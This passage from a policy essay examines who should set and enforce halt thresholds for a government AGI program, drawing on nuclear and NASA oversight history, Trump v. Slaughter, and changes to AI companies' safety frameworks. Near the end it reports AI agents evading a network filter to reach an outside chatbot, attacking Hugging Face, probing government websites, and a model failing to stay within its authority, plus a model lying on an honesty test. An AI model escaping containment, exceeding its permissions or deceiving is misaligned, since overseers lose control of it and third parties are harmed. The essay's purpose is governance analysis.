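A statute can at least control the reasons the board gives. It could require the board to disclose its risk estimate alongside the legal limit, at least to cleared legislators, and forbid the board to cite a rival's progress as grounds for approval. A member who fears the rival could still understate the risk, because the estimates are so uncertain, but she would have to defend her number to colleagues who can check her working. An elected official should decide whether the country ought to run a larger risk because of a rival, and answer for that decision.

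### Why Congress separated promotion from regulation

The Atomic Energy Commission shows the risk of having one organization both promote and restrain a technology. From 1954 it had to encourage private nuclear power while licensing reactors and protecting the public from them. In 1961 it gave its regulatory staff their own director, but both sides of the agency still answered to the same commissioners. At hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety criteria. Critics accused the commission of suppressing such doubts to protect the industry.

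Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It moved licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and weapons production to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

Separation did not immediately produce a strict regulator. Many of the NRC's first staff came from the old commission and brought its habits with them. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's regulation.

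The 1974 act also left the government's weapons plants outside the NRC's authority, a gap that matters more for AI. The department that had to meet production targets went on judging its own safety. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the government had shielded these plants from independent oversight during the Cold War to maximize output, and workers, neighbors and the environment suffered serious harm. Congress created the DNFSB only in 1988, after revelations of reckless operations. A government AGI program resembles those plants more than it resembles a private power station, because the state would own the dangerous technology and want as much of it as quickly as possible.

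### Advice, permission and control of waivers

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) describes its role as giving "recommendations and advice" to the president and the energy secretary. The Energy Department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but may reject them. The board's influence comes from its expertise and from the embarrassment the department would face for refusing publicly.

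Even a body that only advises needs access to information. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the access of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), and Congress responded by strengthening the board's right to information. In July 2025, DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the department had denied none of its written requests in the previous six months. A year later, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials in half a year. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported that the board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases. The Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* reported that the board could not carry out a review of the testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity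 at the Pantex plant.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) lost its quorum, the minimum number of members for certain formal actions, when its chair retired in January 2025 (American Nuclear Society, *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*). Another member's term ended that October, which left Patricia Lee as the only member (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). The White House has not nominated enough people to fill the seats, and the plants the board oversees have kept running. The Department of Energy attributed its handling of the board's outstanding requests to the missing quorum. In April 2026 the board replied that the department's duty to cooperate did not depend on a quorum (DNFSB, 2026). Whether or not anyone intended it here, an administration can weaken an advisory board by leaving seats empty and then treating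 the vacancies as a reason not to answer it.

The NRC has much stronger powers. Nobody may operate a commercial power reactor in the United States without its license, and it can order a reactor to shut down. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Because applicants need permission first, they cannot proceed while the NRC delays or does not respond. The NRC also provides a precedent for requiring one federal agency to get another's permission. Most of its licensees are companies, but the 1974 act requires the Energy Department to get an NRC license for certain facilities, including a permanent store for high-level nuclear waste.

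After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its seven crew members, the accident investigation board proposed a different kind of power. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. NASA required that the tank shed no debris, but it had shed foam on most flights, and managers had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. The standard they applied loosened with each safe landing, although the written requirement stayed strict. When a large piece came off during a launch in October 2002, they did not classify it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve the problem before flying again.

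The investigators recommended an independent authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. An AI program's technical body would need the same control over waivers and anomalies, because builders who can't raise a threshold may ask for an exception for one training run or classify a worrying test result as an error.

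NASA carried out part of this. Before the shuttle returned to flight in 2005, it gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. In 2006 it replaced that system with one run largely through engineering leaders at each NASA center. Under its later rules, technical authorities receive funding separately from the programs they oversee, and unresolved disagreements can go up to the administrator.

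In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against the next launch because foam might still destroy the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. The flight landed safely, and Griffin explained his reasons in public, so the risk was not hidden by habit, as it had been before. However, he was also responsible for finishing the space station before the shuttle retired. A technical authority inside the builders' organization can make disagreement visible, but the person at the top still decides between safety and the schedule.

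| Body | Legal power | What happens if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| DNFSB | Advises, with a right to access and a response | The energy secretary may reject the advice |
| NRC | Licenses reactors and can close them | The reactor may not run |
| Technical authority proposed for NASA | Owns requirements and waivers, and verifies launch readiness | The program cannot waive the requirement; in NASA's version, the administrator can overrule |

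For the halt threshold, the technical body should have the NRC's power and the control over waivers described in the NASA proposal. The DNFSB is still a useful model for appointments and for working inside a secret government complex, but its recent history is a reason to be wary of copying its legal powers.

### Removal after Trump v. Slaughter

Nine months after Hastings-Woodhouse published her proposal, American law on such boards changed. Congress had long protected members of many agencies by letting the president dismiss them only for cause, typically "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*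 that the commission's for-cause protection was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld it.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to him. It counted making binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in federal court as uses of that power. A board that could forbid a federal program to train a model would probably be using executive power too. A president has, if anything, a stronger claim to control a defense program than to control a consumer regulator, though a lawyer could argue that the Court was discussing power over private parties and that restraining another part of the government is different.

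The Court left room for exceptions. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it allowed a Federal Reserve governor to stay in office while she fought her dismissal, by a 5–4 vote, according to Ballotpedia. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Federal Reserve's protection rests on its "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the first national banks. An AI board would have no comparable history.

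The other possible exception, for investigative powers, is more useful. The Supreme Court noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may merely assist Congress in making laws, so Congress might be able to protect the members of a body that only tests models and reports to it. But Congress could not safely let the findings of a body that answers to it trigger a halt to a federal program. That arrangement would resemble the one the Court struck down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), in which the Comptroller General, an officer removable by Congress, determined budget cuts that the president then had to carry out.

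Some protections remain even if the president can remove members at will. Berry (2026), in *Supreme Court Ends the Ninety-Year Experiment of Independent Agencies*, lists three for the existing commissions. The Senate must still confirm replacements, the president cannot fill vacant seats with acting officials, and limits on how many members may come from one party still apply "for the time being". A new statute would have to include these protections. The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress can require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts.

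How well such rules work depends on what happens when the board cannot vote. At the weapons plants, work continues when the board lacks a quorum, so vacancies weaken oversight. If training requires the board's approval, vacancies stop the program, which gives a president who wants the model a reason to keep the seats filled.

The wording of the voting rule also affects whether a president can gain control of the board by dismissing members. Suppose the board has five seats, at most three of them for the president's party, and approval takes four votes. If the president dismisses the other two members, the remaining three cannot approve anything until the Senate confirms someone else. If the statute instead requires two-thirds of the members present, and three make a quorum, the same three can approve anything. The board should also need fewer votes to order a halt than to lift one, so that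 it can still stop a dangerous run when some seats are vacant.

Under this arrangement, a hostile Senate could stop the program by refusing to confirm anyone, and a president could nominate a compliant member of the other party. The arrangement makes dismissing dissenters less useful to a president in a hurry, but it offers little protection against a president and Senate who both want the board to approve.

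*Trump v. Slaughter* does not bind other countries, which can delegate more to an independent body. Britain's civil nuclear regulator licenses the sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield where the state makes its nuclear warheads. In 2018 a court fined the company running them £1 million over an electrical accident, after the regulator prosecuted it. Outside regulation of a state weapons program is evidently possible despite secrecy and the demands of national defense.

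### Experts, capture and politics

Even a well-protected board could be hard to staff, because most people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them, and a government program might recruit the same people. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking to government testers, defense evaluation specialists and independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. She warns against treating machine learning publications as a qualification, citing a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk.

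The same survey found that familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how people perceived the risk. Requiring such knowledge might therefore produce a more worried board than requiring general eminence would, and the program's supporters will call it stacked. That objection would be fair if the board also set the acceptable risk. If it only judges whether a safety case meets a limit set by the legislature, knowing how such cases can fail is an ordinary qualification for the job. The board would also need a manageable number of people. The NRC has nearly 3,000 employees to oversee dozens of power plants, while this board would watch one program and mainly its largest model.

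Overseers may also come to share the outlook of the people they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) prepared an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for an inspection. The NRC had the legal power to issue the order, but staff agreed to let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

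Capture could be worse in an AGI program. The board would have only one organization to watch, would share its secrets and perhaps its buildings, and would have no reason to exist if the program closed. Barring people who leave the board from working for the program or its contractors for some years would help, but it would make recruitment harder. The board could assign some of its staff to argue against each safety case, and the inspector general's report on Davis-Besse suggests that someone should audit the board too. These measures would reduce the risk of capture but not eliminate it. Capture is a weaker objection to an independent body when the alternative is to leave the decision with the builders, who already share the program's interests.

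Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has raised the problem of political pressure on any single body. Politicians who want to help some developers or punish others have an obvious reason to pressure an agency that can stop the most valuable models. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers, who would opt in and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. Several certifiers are harder to pressure than one, and this may suit a market with several developers. But a government program would be the only customer and could take its model to the most lenient certifier. For such a program, requiring agreement between two bodies that answer to different authorities would address Ball's concern better than letting the program choose between them.

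Some critics would say that unelected experts should not have this power. The Supreme Court majority made a version of this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*, saying that people should know whom to blame and whom to fire when power is used badly. It added that agencies insulated from the president tend to become more subservient to Congress, so their independence from politics is partly an illusion. A writer for Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, suggests that partisan polarization had overwhelmed the ideal of neutral expert commissions long before the ruling.

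This objection is much weaker if the board only applies a limit set by elected legislators, publishes its reasons where secrecy allows, and can be overruled by a new statute. Presidential control does not guarantee accountability either. Voters cannot punish a president for approving a dangerous training run they don't know about, and in a secret program they might learn of it only after a disaster.

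### How far existing bodies fall short

The closest American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. The Commerce Department reorganized and renamed the US AI Safety Institute to form CAISI in June 2025, and made it industry's main government contact for testing. The department also promotes American AI, and CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models. It can tell officials that a model is dangerous but cannot order anyone to stop training it. The campaign group ControlAI wants Congress to make CAISI an independent regulator outside the Commerce Department, led by commissioners with staggered terms. That would give it power over companies, but after *Trump v. Slaughter*, staggered terms would do little to stop a president from dismissing the commissioners. The law would also need to cover the government's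 own models expressly.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a large technical staff and tests companies' models before release, which partly answers the worry that a government can't hire people with the expertise for this work. But the institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers also want the AI industry to grow, as the Atomic Energy Commission wanted nuclear power to grow. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. If the British government built AGI itself, the institute would be testing its own employer's work.

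The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. An auditor might discover that a company had ignored its own threshold, but could not make the company stop, because the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The accord also applies only to the companies that signed it, so a federal program that trained its own model would have no auditor unless the government chose to appoint one.

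## Leaving thresholds to program leadership

If a government neither fixes halt thresholds in law nor assigns them to an outside body, the program's leaders will set them. AI companies have set their own thresholds since 2023. Twelve had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so there is a record of what developers do with thresholds they are free to change. There are also serious arguments for giving them that freedom.

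### The case for leadership

The people who train a model learn what it can do before anyone else, and they are often the first to notice that a threshold is badly drawn. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. A year later it concluded that this ability, at the level first described, did not require the stronger safeguards the threshold triggered. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. A legislature would have taken far longer to make these corrections.

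Leaders can also act quickly. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Governments can shorten their chains of command too. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence that the United States set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A board that has to assemble a quorum of cleared members will be slower than that.

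The leaders of a state program would also see intelligence about rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a division within the project to track adversaries' progress. Someone has to weigh the danger of continuing development against the danger of a rival reaching AGI first. The leaders are in a position to do this, but a technical body barred from considering rivals could judge only the first danger.

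Finally, a leader who sets the threshold is accountable for the result. When several bodies share the authority, the board can blame the builders for misleading tests, and the builders can blame the board for approving them. Engineers may also respect a limit they chose themselves more than one set by outsiders. Builders have their own reasons to want thresholds. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says that without thresholds set in advance, a developer's safety decisions "may become more ad hoc".

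Speed is a reason to let leaders stop work or tighten a threshold without asking anyone. It is a much weaker reason to let them raise one, since a program that has worked for years toward a capability can usually wait two weeks for a second opinion. Leaders' knowledge of a model doesn't require them to make the decision, because they can share it with whoever does. The accountability argument is weak if the program is secret. The argument from intelligence is partly right, which makes it the hardest to answer.

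The 166 experts surveyed in 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The leaders of a government AGI program would be both developer and government, so leaving thresholds to them would raise both concerns.

### Compton's three in a million

The Manhattan Project is a famous precedent for leaders setting themselves a strict limit. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the theory of the bomb, suggested that a nuclear explosion might start fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the sea and burn up the planet. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. By the usual account, Compton decided that work would stop if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than about three in a million.

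That figure comes from a single source. The novelist Pearl Buck reported it in *The American Weekly* in March 1959, after talking to Compton about events 17 years earlier. In her version, the calculated chance was slightly below the limit, and the project continued. Compton's own memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), describes the meeting with Oppenheimer but gives no number. In the memoir, the two men agree that the bomb must never be made unless calculations show firmly that it cannot explode the air or the sea. This condition is stricter than Buck's and, like a safety case, puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed.

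Nobody appears to have produced a wartime paper containing Compton's figure either. The technical report writers usually cite, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the bombs fell on Japan. It compares the energy fusion would release with the energy the heated air would lose as radiation, and finds that the losses always outweigh the gains. It gives no probability and recommends further work. Hans Bethe, who had checked Teller's first estimates in 1942, wrote in 1976 that the chance had never been three in a million, because ignition was impossible. Some later writers have misquoted Compton's figure as one in three million.

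The story still gives some support to the case for leadership. The leaders of a wartime program took an extreme danger seriously and put excellent physicists to work on it. If the memoir is right, they also made continuing the program depend on what the physicists found. But the limit became public 17 years later, along with the news that the result was just under it. That can't reassure outsiders, because they can't tell whether the limit was set before the result was known.

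The number was also a political choice, whoever made it. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 6,900 expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. A few physicists would have accepted that risk on behalf of people who did not know it existed. They could at least answer their question with physics. No comparable calculation would show that a new AI model is safe, so the leaders of an AGI program would have to rely much more on judgement.

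### How companies have changed their own rules

The best modern evidence comes from three companies that have published successive versions of their policies. The table lists the main changes that weakened a rule or left more to the company's discretion. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which get stricter as models become more dangerous. It first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025.

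| Date | Company | Old rule | New rule | How near models were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests after three months of improvements | After six months | Seven months before Claude Opus 4 |
| February 4, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Tests at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Tests "regularly" | A few months before a model set off an internal alert |
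| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic | Define the next level's tests before building a model at the current level | Reconsider all thresholds when safeguards are upgraded | Less than eight weeks before Claude Opus 4 |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is a tracked danger; no allowance for rivals | Persuasion dropped; safeguards may fall if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Three months before its first "High" rating |
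| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security need not stop the most sophisticated insiders working for a state | Need not stop any sophisticated insider | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Delay only in stated situations that depend on rivals | Two weeks after Anthropic said one threshold was becoming hard to rule out |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear whether AI-driven research counts if overall progress stays steady | It does not count | Four months before Anthropic said it had met the threshold |

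The companies also strengthened some rules in the same period. For example, Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programs in March 2025, and in April 2026 it gave an internal oversight trust the power to approve outside reviewers. The table therefore can't show how often companies weaken their rules, but it does show how close many of the weaker rules came to model releases.

#### Anthropic

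In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that the next set of limits would be settled before anyone had a finished model to protect. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported, on the day Claude Opus 4 came out, that the company had dropped this promise. The main list of versions on Anthropic's website did not include the change, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that its policy still contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. But these were general descriptions, without the detailed tests for early warning signs promised in 2023.

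Anthropic's stated reason was that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so defining them level by level made the policy needlessly complex. That is a plausible reason to organize thresholds differently, but it doesn't explain why the company could not write the warning tests in advance under some other heading. Anthropic had also anticipated the next level, writing in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the next model might well need ASL-3.

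The May 2025 change was narrower. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the dangers ASL-3 addressed came mostly from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. This may be right, but an outsider would have found it more convincing if Anthropic had argued it a year earlier, rather than eight days before it had to meet the standard.

The February 2026 rewrite removed the policy's central promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards could not keep up. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while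 others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The reason may be sound as strategy, but it is not evidence that more capable models had become safer, so the change fits the definition of upward drift. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it liked.

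People outside Anthropic had taken the company's promise to pause as binding. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was. The formal procedure did not make it binding, because the board can approve changes proposed by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can appoint four of the seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), but the policy doesn't let it veto changes.

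Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research more than once since. In its July 2026 form, one way to meet it is for AI progress to double, with automation as a plausible cause. The policy works through an example. If developers normally use three times as much compute each year and improve their algorithms threefold, effective compute grows

3 × 3 = 9-fold a year.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. That is a far more demanding test than doubling researchers' productivity. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks in 2026 and found a large gap between the two measures. Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR put the speed-up in capabilities at 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian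 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Self-reported productivity is weak evidence, but a threshold based on it would have stopped work much sooner.

Anthropic then declared that it had met even the demanding version of the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 securities filing in which the company based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The declaration came nine days before the company's shares began trading, an inconvenient time for such an admission, so it is hard to read the July revision as an attempt to keep the threshold out of reach.

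But the declaration did not automatically stop anything. Under the February rewrite, if Anthropic lacks a strong safety argument, it has to delay only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. That requirement may end if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It can still pause in other cases, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

#### OpenAI

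OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, graded dangers from Low to Critical and barred further development of any model that stayed at Critical even after safeguards. The safeguards had to be in place by the time a model reached Critical, not just before release. The April 2025 version kept a similar rule, under which OpenAI would halt development at Critical until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level.

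The same revision dropped persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and other policies. The revision also added the clause about rivals, arguing that one developer's safeguards achieve less once another has released an equally dangerous model. To use the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had changed, say publicly that it was lowering its requirements, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

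OpenAI has hardly changed its definition of Critical in cybersecurity, which describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

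OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first model at Critical. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with safeguards that refuse advanced cyber requests. The release began 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI can argue that it obeyed its rule, which stops work "until we have specified" adequate safeguards. It stopped part of its work before it was sure the model had reached Critical, defined stronger safeguards, and then continued. It also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to evaluate the model first. But a rule with that wording lets the builders end a halt by writing a document. OpenAI decided what the safeguards had to achieve and whether they achieved it, and no outsider had to accept a safety case before training resumed.

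Anthropic and OpenAI both kept a demanding threshold and recognized when models met it or might meet it. But the consequences of crossing it had either weakened or been left to the company from the start. Rules for a government program will have the same problem if they protect the threshold but let the builders decide what happens when a model crosses it.

#### Google DeepMind

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set out critical capability levels and how often the company aimed to test for them. The February 2025 version replaced those intervals with regular testing. It also dropped the level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves, and added an approach to deceptive behavior. In a new passage, Google warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections.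 Google attributed the revision as a whole to what it had learned from applying the framework and from outside experts.

At that time Google had not reported any model at a critical level. Later in 2025 it disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, a warning line below the critical level. The third version, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of some models. Google's record therefore shows drift less clearly. The loss of fixed test intervals still matters, because a promise of only "regular" tests sets no deadline for the company to meet.

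Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly treat company frameworks as a way to hold developers to account. When a company weakens its framework, it therefore also weakens the commitments such a law can hold it to.

### When builders were cautious

Builders have also applied thresholds earlier than they had to. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having shown that the model needed it. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* explains that Anthropic's rule at the time was to treat a model as above a threshold unless the company could show that the model was well below it. OpenAI similarly rated ChatGPT Agent "High" for biological danger as a precaution in July 2025, and in February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex the first precautionary "High" in cybersecurity. Google put safeguards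 against biological and chemical misuse on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early warning.

These decisions are good evidence that builders do not always wait for proof of danger. But they required fairly little sacrifice, because a company that assigns a "High" rating or ASL-3 can still sell the model once it adds safeguards. Halting is a much larger sacrifice, so a leader who readily assigns precautionary ratings may still be reluctant to stop.

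OpenAI gave up more in its later decisions in 2026. In September it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, with a few exceptions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to a September 20 training run in which an agent got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

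OpenAI's managers were evidently serious about the new safety requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said in August that staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet them. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out a fuller system, with isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring before wider internal use, and further protections at release.

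These pauses show that builders do sometimes stop, which weakens the case against leaving thresholds to leadership, though less than it first seems. The wider safety drive that summer followed a July attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its agents. The September pause also followed a containment failure. A halt threshold should stop work before the model does something alarming. The pauses show that leaders will react to an incident they can't ignore, especially a public one. They are weaker evidence that leaders will stop for a test score when nothing has gone wrong yet.

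### How a strict rule loosens

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a careful organization can relax its limits without deciding to. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed.

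The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas wore away about a twentieth of an inch of one of them. Engineers ran tests and found that a ring would still seal with nearly twice as much missing, so they judged the joint an acceptable risk. More damage followed on later flights. Each time, they studied it, found an explanation and widened the range of damage they considered normal. In January 1985 gas blew past a primary ring. On a flight that April it burned through a primary ring and damaged its backup. NASA then imposed a formal constraint on launching, and waived it for every flight that followed.

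Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to treat a departure from the standard as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it. On her account, managers held the required reviews, recorded the damage and obtained the required approvals. She rejected the popular explanation that they had broken the rules and knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. If she is right, choosing conscientious leaders or adding paperwork is unlikely to prevent drift.

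Anthropic provides a smaller example of the same pattern. In October 2024 the company reported that it had completed a round of tests three days late. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the required safety margin. Its new policy replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement. Anthropic judged the danger minimal in every instance, and it was probably right. The shuttle engineers had also been right on 24 flights. Each breach gave them a reason to think the rule was too strict, and an organization that learns only from the breaches it survives will keep reaching that conclusion.

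Ambiguous tests make drift easier. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, because cold stiffened the rings. NASA managers pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a warm day. The engineers couldn't prove a link between cold and leaks from so few flights, and their own managers overruled them. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although NASA usually required the contractor to show that it was safe. If an AI program allows the same reversal, every uncertain test will count in favor of continuing.

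Builders can also dispute whether a test applies. xAI's policy required its models' rate of lying on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, to stay below 50 percent. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reported that a week after adopting the policy, the company released a programming model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because xAI had kept the power to decide which models the threshold covered, it could release the model without raising the threshold.

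Vaughan's account doesn't depend on sunk cost, which works differently. By the time a trained model fails a test, the program has already spent most of the money, and its leaders have promised results. If they stop, that spending becomes a visible loss, while the disaster they might have prevented remains hypothetical. Safeguards compete for the same resources. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to its computing costs. Leaders who want to avoid a loss will look hardest for errors in the test that a model has just failed, so even honest corrections will tend to raise the threshold.

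Rivalry gives builders a reason to loosen their own limits that sounds public-spirited. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how several companies now allow themselves to lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Each such decision can look harmless because the danger already exists. But if every company compares itself with the least careful one, one company's lapse can loosen the rules for all of them. OpenAI has since proposed shared limits, partly because a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

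### What a government monopoly would change

A state that controlled all AGI development within its borders would remove some of these pressures. Legal experts told NPR that Anthropic's investors might make it harder for the company to delay a risky model. A public program would have no shareholders, so it could delay a model without a fall in share price. It also would not have to release a model to earn revenue or keep up with a domestic competitor, so it would have little need for a clause that lets safeguards fall to the level of a rival's product.

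The other mechanisms can operate without market competition. NASA had a monopoly on American crewed spaceflight both when it came to accept O-ring damage as normal and when it did the same with foam from the shuttle's fuel tank. Its tests were ambiguous, and small breaches of its standards seemed to do no harm. Sunk cost could be worse in a state program, because a president who has spent an Apollo-sized budget on AGI has also staked a reputation on it, and no competitor is ready to continue the work if the program stops.

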